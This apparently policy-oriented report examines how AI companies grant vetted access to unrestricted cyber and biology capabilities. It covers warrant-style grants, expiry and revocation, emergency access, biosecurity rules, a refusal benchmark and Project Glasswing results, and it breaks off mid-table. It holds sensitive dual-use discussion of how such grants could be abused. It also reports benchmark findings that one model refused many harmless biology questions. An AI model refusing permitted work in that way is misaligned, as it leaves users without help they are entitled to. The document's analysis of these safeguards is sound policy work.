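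In 2007, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a company and applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a licence to buy radioactive material. They received it within 28 days. They then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them far more than the original allowed.

Fake applications would also let an issuer estimate what share of such applications it catches. If it caught all of 59 fakes, it could be about 95% confident of catching at least 95% of similar applications. Helton ran one informal test of this kind on Anthropic's programme, using a real name and an honest career. Both companies publish at least some of their criteria, but neither publishes how well its checks work.

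The hardest thing to audit is whether the programme itself reduced harm. Companies publish counts of the flaws their models find, but an auditor would also need to know how many of those flaws defenders fixed sooner because of the access, and whether any attacks began with an approved account. If Anthropic admitted equally qualified firms from the Red Team Access queue in random order, an auditor could compare how quickly the early firms' clients fixed serious flaws with how quickly the clients of firms still waiting did. This would measure the benefit fairly well but provide almost no information about the harm, because attacks by approved users are probably so rare that none would occur during the study.

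### A minimum public report

An issuer could publish a basic annual report without revealing any client's secrets. For each tier, it would contain at least the following:

| Heading | What to count |
|---|---|
| Applications | How many arrived, from what types of applicant, and the median time to a decision |
| Decisions | How many the issuer approved as requested, narrowed or refused, with the general grounds, and how many applicants withdrew |
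| Active grants | How many holders and users there are, and how many have zero data retention |
| Revocations | How many grants the issuer ended early, and why |
| Incidents | Confirmed misuse, stolen credentials, agents that left the scope, and breaches of the log |
| Audits | How many grants an outsider examined, and how many had violations |

Anthropic and OpenAI presumably have most of these numbers already. They may worry that a long list of incidents would make them look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing, which is a good argument for requiring the same report from everyone. Some details could not be published until an investigation ended, as with wiretaps.

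A second source can reveal discrepancies in an official count. The lawyer Albert Gidari noticed that four phone companies had counted about three times as many wiretaps in 2014 as the official Wiretap Report did. One order can cover several phones, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap would have gone unnoticed without the companies' own figures. With AI grants, the vendor could count the accounts it unlocked and an outside issuer could count the grants it approved. An auditor could then compare the two records and investigate if the vendor had unlocked more accounts than the grants covered.

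## Expiry, renewal and revocation

A grant can expire on a fixed date or last until someone revokes it. The difference matters most when everyone forgets about the grant. Alder Security's fourteen-day grant to test the water utility ends on 25 January regardless. A standing permission would keep working, so a thief who stole a login from the firm months after the job could still use it.

### The 30-day wiretap

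The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* bars judges from authorising a wiretap for longer than its objective requires, or for more than 30 days at a time. The police must also stop once they have achieved the objective. An AI grant could copy both limits. If Alder Security delivers its final report to Northmere Water on day nine, its access should end that day. If the utility fixes the gateway in March and wants the testers to check the repair, they can apply for another day or two.

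The 30 days start when the police first listen in, or ten days after the judge issues the order, whichever comes first. AI grants need a similar rule because setting up access takes time. Customers who use Anthropic's Mythos models through a cloud provider wait about five business days after approval. If a fourteen-day grant began at approval, about half of it would pass before the customer had access.

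To continue a wiretap past the limit, the police must apply again. They must tell the judge what it has produced so far, or explain why it has produced nothing, and the judge must find again that there is probable cause and that other methods won't work. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to include some direct quotations from the intercepted conversations. Alder Security could likewise report which targets it had finished, what kinds of flaw it had found and what it would do with more time.

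Repeated extensions can keep a wiretap running for nearly two years. The U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025* counts 1,242 extensions, which averaged 30 days each, and the average wiretap ran for 47 days. Judges extended one federal order ten times, to 330 days. A wiretap in Queens, New York, that ended in 2024 lasted 683 days after 24 extensions, according to the U.S. Courts. A big drug investigation may need that long, but reviewers probably read a 24th application less carefully than the first. An issuer could allow two extensions and send any further request to a reviewer who hasn't seen the case.

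### Just-in-time access

Companies often set much shorter limits for their own computer administrators, who may be able to read everyone's files or delete a database. In Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management service, an employee who is eligible for a powerful role doesn't have its powers until she activates the role and gives a reason. The company can also make her prove her identity again or wait for a colleague's approval. The powers lapse after a set time, which the company can cap at between one and 24 hours. Security engineers call this just-in-time access.

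The same split would make short AI grants practical. After vetting Alder Security, the issuer could keep the firm eligible for a year but activate its access only after checking each job. Between jobs, the firm would have no unlocked model to steal. During a job, each tester could reactivate the access every morning with a physical security key, so a thief who took over a session in the evening would soon lose it.

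Eligibility can expire too. Microsoft e-mails the employee 14 days before the end date and again one day before. For a fourteen-day grant, the first warning would arrive on the first day, so an issuer would need different intervals. The employee can request an extension, with a reason, and an administrator approves or refuses it. But the system also allows permanent assignments, so a company that buys just-in-time access can still have administrators whose powers never end. An administrator can also extend someone's role without a request or a second person's approval.

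### What expires in the 2026 programmes

Anthropic's API keys for Defense Access last at most seven days, but when a key expires, the customer can create another and the permission continues. The limit shortens the time a thief can use a stolen key and does not limit the customer. It is an improvement on ordinary keys, which Anthropic lets customers set to last anywhere from three hours to forever.

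From 15 December, Defense Access won't allow API keys. Anthropic recommends replacing them with the method described in its *Workload Identity Federation*. The customer's own login system confirms the identity of the program requesting access to Claude, and Anthropic returns a token that expires within minutes. A thief who copies the token has very little time to use it, but the customer's program can keep getting new ones for as long as the permission lasts.

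Neither company's published rules set an end date for the permission itself or a procedure for renewing it. Under OpenAI's rules, an individual can instead lose approval by turning off Advanced Account Security, no longer having a qualifying hardware key, or moving to a plan that doesn't qualify. Fixing the problem doesn't restore the approval. After a security lapse, the user has to verify their identity again, and OpenAI may still refuse them. But someone who keeps meeting OpenAI's conditions could apparently stay approved for years after leaving security work.

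OpenAI relies on organisations to report changes themselves. The contract in its application form requires customers to notify OpenAI of any material change to the information in their application, and treats failure to do so as a serious breach. The duty is reasonable, but a firm whose best testers have all left has little reason to report it. A renewal form would at least require the firm to state whether its information had changed.

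OpenAI's rules include one fixed date, 1 February 2027, when the company will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API. Only customers with existing approval can use that model. OpenAI tells them to move to the most capable cyber model available to them, so they may well end up with a stronger one.

### How much an end date helps

The duration of misuse depends on whether the grant runs out before somebody stops the misuse. If a grant lasts L days and misuse begins on day t, then

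duration of misuse = the smaller of (L − t) and (D + C),

where D is the time it takes to detect the misuse and C is the time it takes to cut off access.

Suppose misuse begins at a random moment in a 14-day grant, detection takes 30 days, and access ends as soon as the misuse is detected. The grant always expires before detection, so exposure lasts seven days on average, compared with 30 days under a standing grant.

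If detection and cut-off together take r days, and r is shorter than the grant, the average is r − r²/(2L). The table compares slow and fast detection.

| Length of grant | Average misuse if stopping it takes 30 days | Average misuse if stopping it takes 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 0.5 days |
| 14 days | 7 days | 1.9 days |
| 30 days | 15 days | 1.9 days |
| 1 year | 28.8 days | 2.0 days |
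| No end date | 30 days | 2 days |

An end date mainly limits the harm from misuse that the issuer is slow to detect. If the issuer could reliably spot misuse within two days, a fourteen-day limit would make almost no difference. Slow detection is the more realistic assumption for penetration testers, because their permitted work looks so much like an attack.

Assuming a random start is generous, because a criminal who obtained the grant by fraud would begin on the first day and have all fourteen days, though that is still less than half of 30. A deadline also gives criminals a reason to hurry. The hackers who broke into six Mexican government bodies needed just over a week, so a fourteen-day grant would have been long enough.

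Automatic renewal eliminates the entire gain. If the grant renews every fourteen days without review, the end date never takes effect and the average goes back to 30 days.

A review at each renewal recovers some of the gain, depending on how often the reviewer notices misuse. Suppose the reviewer notices it half the time. In the first fourteen days of misuse there is one renewal, on average after seven days. The misuse lasts for those seven days and has an even chance of continuing for the other seven, which makes an average of 10.5 days. The next fourteen days add half that, or 5.25 days, because half the cases have already ended. The last two days before detection add about 0.5. The total is about 16 days, roughly half the exposure under automatic renewal. A reviewer who notices misuse nine times out of ten reduces the total to about 8.5 days.

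### Cutting off access early

Both companies can end access whenever they see a need. Anthropic may withdraw it if it sees violations of its policies, and the only specific ground it lists is serving customers without approval. OpenAI's contract allows it to take any action it considers necessary for safety, including ending an organisation's access without a refund. These broad powers help the companies respond to threats nobody predicted, but they also leave honest firms unsure what could end their access.

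A warrant-style grant should list the triggers for suspension or revocation and state which ones take effect immediately. If a tester reports a lost security key, the service can suspend that tester's access without human review. The same should happen if Northmere withdraws its consent, since the grant depends on that consent. Neither company's guide describes a way for the owner of a target to stop a test. Other triggers, such as a run of strange requests that may be part of the job, need a person's judgement.

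Revocation can be quick once someone decides to act. OpenAI's customers can change a project's access, which takes up to about 15 minutes to apply, or a user's role, which takes about 10. OpenAI doesn't publish a time for its own revocations. Fifteen minutes is trivial next to 30 days of undetected misuse, but it matters when someone is watching an attack happen, because an agent can run many commands in that time.

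Signed tokens can make the cut-off much slower. If the model service checks only the signature and the end date, Alder Security's token will work until 25 January even if the issuer revokes the grant on the 14th. To shorten the delay, the service could check every request against a list of revoked grants, or the issuer could sign tokens that last ten minutes and stop signing new ones when it revokes the grant. Neither remedy works on a downloaded model because, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out, the developer can no longer revoke access to that copy.

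### What revocation can't undo

The exposure formula assumes that the danger ends when the access does. This is roughly true if an attacker needs the model at every step, for example to direct an agent through an unfamiliar network, but false if the attacker needs only one answer. An exploit that Alder Security writes on day three will still work on day fifteen, and the testers will remember how they found the flaw.

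How long the output stays dangerous depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness behind it.

| Capability | What the holder keeps afterwards | Suitable for temporary release? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware analysis | Reports and rules for detecting attacks, which are of limited use to an attacker | Yes |
| Directing an agent through a network | Copied data and any access already gained, but no help with the next step | Mostly |
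| Exploits for software that owners update quickly | Code that loses its value as they install the fix | Yes, if the holder reports the flaw promptly |
| Exploits for equipment that owners rarely update | Code that may work for years | Rarely |
| A complete method for making a dangerous pathogen | Knowledge that no software update can make harmless | No |

For the last two rows, even a short grant in effect gives the holder the capability permanently, so the issuer should decide as if the grant had no time limit. Approval may sometimes still be justified. Northmere has a good reason to learn whether its pump controllers are vulnerable, and a criminal might find the same flaw anyway. But the issuer should give the fourteen-day limit no weight.

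An issuer can sometimes limit what the holder keeps. Alder Security could run its exploits against the spare controllers inside a locked-down environment that shows whether each exploit worked but doesn't let the testers copy the code. A skilled tester could still reconstruct some of it from memory. The issuer could also ask the firm to delete its copies after the job and sign a statement saying it has done so, although nobody could check that it had deleted all of them.

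### Emergency grants

Suppose Northmere's staff find an intruder in their network at 2 a.m. on a Saturday and have no grant. Defense Access covers incident response, but Anthropic aims to decide on an application in two days. OpenAI gives no fixed time and warns that the whole process may take longer than the identity check. Neither company's guide describes an emergency route.

U.S. wiretap law lets specially designated officers begin a wiretap without a court order in certain emergencies, such as an immediate danger of death or serious injury, if they apply for an order within 48 hours. They must still have grounds on which a judge could have approved the wiretap. Without an order, they must stop as soon as they obtain the conversation they wanted. If the wiretap ends without an order, the person named in the application still gets a notice.

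An emergency AI grant could work in much the same way. A duty officer at the issuer would first call Northmere back on a number already on file, because fake emergencies are an old trick for getting people to skip their usual checks. The officer would then unlock malware analysis and incident response for the utility's own systems. Northmere would have to submit a full application within 48 hours, and would lose access if it didn't apply in time or the issuer refused.

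If a judge refuses to approve an emergency wiretap afterwards, the law treats the recordings as illegally obtained, which largely removes the reason for making them. But an exploit written under an emergency grant still works after the issuer decides it should never have approved the grant. Emergency grants should therefore exclude exploit writing in nearly all cases. Defenders trying to remove an intruder rarely need it.

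Doing the checks before the emergency would be better still. A utility or hospital could prove its identity and become eligible for incident response in advance, then activate the access within minutes when something went wrong. OpenAI's Daybreak switch, which is off until the user turns it on, already works a little like this for approved customers. But OpenAI's guides don't mention a requirement to give a reason or a time limit after which the switch turns off.

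### When a holder loses access

Ending access at the wrong moment can do harm too. If Northmere's staff are using a model to trace the intruder and lose access at 4 a.m., the intruder gets more time near the pumps. Access might end because of a false alarm, a billing problem or a government order like the one that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

Sensible security rules cause some lockouts. An OpenAI user who has lost every way of signing in can recover the account with a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours to get back in. The delay gives the real owner time to notice a thief. It would also keep an honest responder out for most of an incident, so anyone who might need the account at night should register a spare hardware key.

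Issuers should give advance notice when a grant is about to expire, so that the holder can finish the work or apply for more time. If the issuer suspects misuse, it should suspend the grant first and explain immediately afterwards, because a dishonest holder would spend the notice period collecting exploits. When OpenAI revokes an individual's access, it sends a notice saying which eligibility requirement changed, which is often enough information for the person to fix the problem. In its contract for organisations, OpenAI doesn't promise notice or reasons.

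Appeals are available in some cases but not others. ConductAtlas, a site that archives company policies, quotes a general OpenAI promise that users can appeal if they think the company has made a mistake. But support staff can't override a Daybreak verification decision, even for the user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, who lost access through OpenAI's error. Anthropic has an appeal form for banned accounts but sets no deadline for replying. Its programme guide mentions no appeal form for customers who lose only their special access.

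Appeals uncover mistakes. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded. Most of these users were presumably very different from vetted security professionals, and the rate for grant holders could be higher or lower. Only about 3.5% of bans were appealed, and the figures don't show how many of the others were wrong.

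A slow appeal against revocation is nearly worthless when a grant lasts only fourteen days. A reviewer who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal within 48 hours, or within a few hours if the holder is responding to an attack. If the holder wins, the issuer should extend the grant by the number of days lost.

The issuer can also avoid some of the harm by narrowing access before ending it. If Alder Security's requests look suspicious, the service could block exploit writing immediately and leave log analysis available until someone has spoken to the firm. Anthropic already reserves the right to narrow a customer's permission as well as revoke it. Microsoft's service stops a company from removing its last active Global Administrator. During a confirmed attack, an issuer could similarly keep defensive access open for at least one responder at the victim organization, unless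 that person is the suspect.

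## Vetted access for biological research

A vulnerable server can be patched much faster than people can be protected from a new pathogen, since a new vaccine takes months at best. An outbreak can also spread to people the attacker never meant to harm. A scientist can't unlearn a dangerous method when access ends, so safety depends almost entirely on whether the issuer was right to approve that access.

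Biological knowledge is much harder to misuse than a software exploit. A criminal needs only a computer to use a working exploit, but needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill to use a biological design. Governments have controlled some of these for decades, so the conditions on a grant of AI access don't have to be the only barrier.

### Physical control points

So far, AI seems to help people more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised study of 153 people in which AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete virology-related laboratory tasks, though the novices made modest progress on intermediate steps. In another study, of computer tasks only, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with just the internet. Models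 have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so the laboratory result may be out of date.

Turning a computer design into a physical thing requires making the DNA, which most laboratories order from a supplier. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy on screening these orders. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that anyone who receives federal life sciences money will have to buy from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised.

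The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it doesn't bind privately funded buyers. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter, signed in June by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that calls on Congress to close this gap by making screening compulsory. Many screening programs also look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can design sequences that look quite different but do the same thing.

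Physical controls would have to be very good to make up for the greater harm. Suppose that misuse of the most dangerous biological knowledge does a million times as much harm as honest use does good (an invented ratio, like the earlier ones). Under the earlier rule for weighing harm against benefit, the issuer should approve only applicants whose chance of being malicious is below about one in a million. The earlier check left a risk of about 1 in 19,000 among the people it approved, which is more than 50 times too high. If physical controls stopped 90% of attempts, the risk would still be about five times too high, so they would have to stop about 98%.

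### Select agents

The strictest American controls cover select agents, a list of several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins that includes the Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. A laboratory that wants to keep one goes through these steps:

1. The laboratory applies to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture. It lists the agents, the work, the rooms and everyone who will have access, and it appoints a "responsible official" to make sure that people follow the rules.
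2. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment of each person. It checks fingerprints and databases for anything that legally disqualifies them, such as a serious criminal conviction or involvement with terrorism.
3. Inspectors visit the laboratory. They can return later without warning.
4. The agency issues a registration that lasts up to three years. The laboratory must keep an inventory and a record of who entered, get permission before sending an agent elsewhere, and report any theft, loss or release immediately. It has to amend the registration before adding an agent or starting a different kind of work.

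This is much closer to a warrant than anything the AI companies offer, because the approver doesn't profit from the decision, and the permission applies to named people and places and expires.

But the FBI's assessment mostly covers what someone has already done. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who worked with the bacterium legitimately, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must now also judge whether each person is suitable and monitor them for worrying changes in behaviour. An AI company can't do this for a customer's staff, so it would have to rely on the customer.

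### Biosafety committees

Universities that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and work with engineered DNA must have an institutional biosafety committee to review experiments. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A researcher describes the planned experiment, and the committee decides what containment it needs and whether it may go ahead. Riskier experiments cannot start until the committee approves them.

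The rules may soon also cover natural pathogens and toxins that can harm people, under changes NIH (2026) proposed in August. Each institution would give NIH a written assurance of compliance, valid for four years, and publish its committee's membership online. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) invited responses until 19 October and presented the draft as a way to strengthen the committees while reducing bureaucracy for low-risk work.

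These committees were designed mainly to prevent accidents. The government has separate rules for dual-use research because an experiment can be safe for the people in the lab and still produce a result that someone else could use as a weapon.

### Dual-use research after the 2025 order

Under a policy published in 2024, researchers with federal funding had to check their projects against a list of dangerous agents and types of experiment. If a project matched, a committee at their institution reviewed it, and the funding agency had to approve a plan for reducing the risk. Projects that might make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic also had to be reviewed by a government department. COGR, an association of research institutions, complained that the policy vastly expanded the range of research needing review and put substantial new burdens on its members.

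The policy took effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14292, which required the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. The order also stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. According to a University of Maine summary, NIH ended its support for such projects in "countries of concern" and places without adequate oversight, and suspended it everywhere else.

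The replacement came more than ten months late. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It lists seven outcomes that can put research in this category, such as making an agent resistant to treatment or bringing back an extinct one, if the consequences for society could be serious. Research that might produce such an outcome can still get funding, but only after several reviews:

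1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could fall into the category, and an official at the institution certifies the application under penalty of law.
2. If it might, the researcher and an institutional committee weigh the risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding the project, they also write a plan that changes the experiment to avoid the banned outcomes.
3. A single national review body makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security.
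4. The funding agency decides. If it pays for the work, the institutional committee checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

A researcher who unexpectedly gets a dangerous result must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Breaking the rules can cost an institution its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Each year, the national body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the projects that researchers declared harmless. A false declaration therefore has at most about a one in four chance of being audited that year, which is low for something this serious but much better than relying on trust.

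This national body is less independent than the policy's label, "independent third-party", suggests. The agencies that fund the research set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Still, it must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations. The White House's trusted-partner scheme for AI models has none of these requirements.

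Microbiologists have criticised the policy for banning too much. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease. The definition is broad enough that competent reviewers could disagree about what "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

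Much of the system was still unfinished this autumn. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until NIH sets its own requirements. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the national body, 17 November for the agencies' guidance, and mid-January 2027 for institutions to set up their committees. The 2024 policy is no longer in force, but the pause on flagged research lasts until the guidance and the reviewers are in place.

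The new policy places few restrictions on AI. Its ban excludes purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. The rules apply once a researcher proposes to make an agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of officials will monitor AI in biology instead. It makes sense to apply the rules to laboratory work, where harm becomes possible, but a scientist who only wants to ask a model a question may then have no approval to show.

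### What the AI companies offer

OpenAI has two access routes for organisations that do biological research. The first gives them access to OpenAI's general-purpose models for biological work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity, proof that the applicant can act for the organisation, and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. Customers may use the access only for the activities in their approved application. These can be as specific as developing one vaccine or as general as "biological data analysis".

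The customer must also guard against insider threats. It needs a way for staff to report misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person in charge of watching for such threats, much like the responsible official in a select agent laboratory. It must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access whenever it thinks safety requires it, and the published terms set no end date.

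The second route gives access to GPT-Rosalind, a model that OpenAI built for the life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it on 16 April for approved business customers in the United States, and OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. On a test of predicting what unpublished RNA sequences do, the best of the model's ten attempts beat more than 95% of past human expert scores. Researchers have good reason to want a model with this ability, which is also why OpenAI should be careful about who can use it.

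OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the preview, requires an organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have good governance and safety oversight, and keep the model secure. The organisation should give access only to people with a defined and approved need. The person who submits the form also shows a government ID and provides basic information about the business. The "clear public benefit" test is more demanding than anything in the cyber programmes, but OpenAI, which sells the model, decides what counts.

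Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program doesn't relax the company's biology safeguards, and Google's Fairwind Program is for cyber defenders. But Anthropic has long allowed exceptions in principle. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, let it give "trusted users" a model with reduced safeguards if other controls made up the difference. Google DeepMind has used a form of vetted access for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Academics can apply for their own copy of the model's parameters if they agree not to use them commercially, a condition that protects Google's business more than the public.

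The biology permissions compare with a warrant-style grant as follows.

| Feature | Select agent registration | Federal review of possible gain-of-function research | OpenAI's biology routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent approver | Yes; a government agency, after an FBI check | Partly; a national body advises, but the funding agency decides | No; OpenAI decides |
| Stated justification | The planned work with each agent | A full assessment of risks and benefits | The intended research and its benefit |
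| Specific scope | Named people, agents, activities and rooms | One project, its key staff and a risk plan | An organisation and its approved uses |
| End date | Up to three years | Yearly review while the project has funding | None in the published terms |
| Record of use | Inventory and entry records, open to inspectors | Compliance records at the institution | The customer monitors access and reports misuse |
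| Revocation | Yes | Yes, by ending the funding | Yes, at OpenAI's discretion |

### BioTIER's three levels

A biology programme also has to decide which knowledge to unlock. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, July 2026) divides biological questions into three sets and recommends a different rule for each. Most of the team work at SecureBio, a research organisation that studies biological threats.

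| Set | Content | Who should get answers | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | The tiny share of knowledge that would help most in causing a catastrophe | Almost nobody, and developers should remove it from training data | 249 |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | Research methods with notable potential for misuse, such as general techniques for engineering viruses | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee them | 149 |
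| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, plus harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone | 144 |

The only exception in the first set is for researchers who test whether a developer has removed the knowledge. Questions about select agents carry an extra label so a developer can keep blocking them even for verified scientists.

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the questions, and each question needed unanimous approval after three rounds of review. The researchers asked 52 models from ten developers all 542 questions, ten times each. Models scored by refusing questions in the first two sets and by answering those in the third. A panel of three AI models judged most of the replies by majority vote.

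Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted sets, while the most permissive model refused 5.6%. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, while most models answered more than 98%. Those it didn't answer were mainly about risky subjects. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, so a biology teacher might also encounter refusals.

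The trade-off can change within weeks, though. In a second test on 2 July, a few weeks after the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of restricted questions, up from 45.5%, and answered almost as many harmless ones as before. GPT-5.5's refusal rate for restricted questions fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. A grant lifts some of a model's restrictions, so what it adds changes whenever the ordinary safeguards do. An issuer should therefore define a grant's scope by subject instead of by what the public model refuses at the time.

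One subject, which Marshall and colleagues keep secret for safety, accounted for 42–45% of the restricted questions that the four most cautious models answered when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question about it. An approval process cannot protect this knowledge if the service already gives it to everyone.

The benchmark measures only refusals, so a confident but useless answer counts the same as an accurate one. It also leaves the middle set, which matters most for grants, largely untested. The refusal score combines the first two sets and assumes an ordinary user, so a model that refused every verified virologist could still get a perfect score. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has systematically deployed the necessary checks for AI and biology. They expect problems with shared logins, uneven oversight between institutions and verifying what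 a scientist intends.

### Specialised tools

Besides chatbots, biologists use many AI tools that work directly with proteins or genomes, and few of these have any safeguards that an authorization could lift. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that 23% of the top biological AI tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. In another survey, only 3% of 375 tools had any safeguard.

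The first two percentages come from a small sample. According to Chan and colleagues, the underlying study found 1,107 tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. The percentages therefore represent 13 tools with high potential for misuse, 8 of which were fully open. The study also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, so developers of the riskier tools didn't seem to be restricting them more. "High potential" doesn't mean that anyone has done harm with these tools, and no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

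Removing dangerous data before training helps, but someone who has the model can retrain it on that data. The developers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers retrained it on data from 110 such viruses and restored a modest ability to recognise coronavirus variants that evade immunity. Users of a downloaded tool have no reason to apply for authorization, so the remaining controls are physical, such as screening DNA orders.

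### Using a research approval as an AI grant

Suppose a vaccine researcher at a public university wants to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise, the question from Wybitul's paper. A biosafety committee has already approved her project. It would save a lot of work if she could send that approval to an AI company and get an unlock with the same scope.

The approval is better evidence of purpose than most penetration testers can provide. It names a project, a virus and a laboratory, and people with no stake in the AI company's sales have reviewed it. The company could call the committee's office to confirm that the approval is genuine.

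A model is most useful to the researcher while she is planning the experiment, but the committee has nothing to approve until she has a plan. If she had to wait for the federal body, that could take three months. An issuer could give her a narrower grant for planning, limited to questions about the published literature, and widen it once the committee agrees.

The committee also may never have considered what a model might teach her when it decided whether her laboratory could handle the virus safely. A general technique for altering one virus may work on others that she has no permission to handle. The committee would need to add a page to its form listing the restricted subjects that the project requires and the people who will ask about them. The model service could then compare her requests with that list. Many committees don't have anyone who knows what current models can do, so they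 would need outside advice.

The committee is also not fully independent. Most of its members can work for the applicant's university, which benefits when her project wins funding. The two outside members help, but a committee that is strict about containment might still be lax about granting AI access, because any harm would fall on people far from campus. For the riskier subjects in BioTIER's middle set, requiring a second approval from the federal review body or a similar body would be safer.

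Many scientists have no committee approval to send to an AI company. The federal rules apply only where there is federal funding, so a start-up with private investors may not have a committee at all, and foreign universities have their own systems. An AI company that accepted only American approvals would shut out good laboratories elsewhere, while accepting every country's approvals would lower its standard to that of the weakest committee. OpenAI avoids this by examining each organisation directly against its own criteria, but this leaves the decision with OpenAI.

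A select agent registration would be the easiest permission to reuse. It already lists the people, the agents and the kind of work, and the FBI has checked everyone on it. Marshall and colleagues' extra label would let a service lift the block on questions about those agents for those people only, and restore it when the registration lapsed. The government would have to confirm each registration privately, since it doesn't publish who holds which agents. Registered researchers already have the pathogen in a freezer, so a model's answer would add less to their abilities than to a stranger's. But having the pathogen also removes the physical barrier that makes other grants of access in biology safer, so a malicious registrant could use the answer the same day.

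## Benefits, costs and limits of restricted access

Whether temporary access is worth granting depends on what defenders do with it, how much it would help an attacker, and whether a simpler measure would work as well.

### Giving defenders a head start

Vetted access is meant to give defenders a capability earlier than attackers get it, or in a stronger form. This is called differential access. Its supporters assume that attackers will get the capability eventually. They can steal a model, wait for an open-weight one or, if they work for a wealthy government, build their own. A developer that refuses everyone may therefore leave defenders facing tools they have never been able to try on their own systems. Supporters call this an offensive overhang.

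Differential access can be loose or strict, depending on how dangerous the model is.

| Approach | What the developer does | When it favours defence |
|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Releases the capability widely and helps important defenders adopt it, for example with money or early access | The capability is modest or already easy to get, so defenders mainly lack staff and funds |
| Manage access | Vets users and gives them different levels of access | The capability is riskier, but the developer can recognise defenders and monitor what they do |
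| Deny by default | Gives access to a select few, or runs the model itself and hands over the results | Misuse could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, and the chosen few protect many other people |

To choose an approach, a developer can rate its model at each hacking skill on a scale from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the level of a well-resourced state). The highest score determines the approach, because an attacker would use the model for what it does best. A model that scores 2 at one skill and 5 at another therefore counts as a 5.

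The developer then looks at how safely each defender could handle the model and how many people depend on it. Microsoft does well on both counts. Northmere Water, the utility in the earlier example, matters a great deal to its customers but probably can't secure a powerful hacking model. It makes more sense to give access to a competent firm that serves many utilities, such as Alder Security.

All of this assumes that defenders can fix flaws about as fast as they find them. Project Glasswing, which gave Anthropic's Mythos models to selected organisations, has tested that assumption on a large scale.

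### What Glasswing has produced

In late May 2026, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about six weeks. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project.

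Mozilla's result is the most convincing of these because it counts flaws that were fixed. Most of the other figures count every flaw found, whether or not it was fixed.

The security company VulnCheck was much less impressed. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger of flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries as of 2 November.

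| Status in the ledger | Entries |
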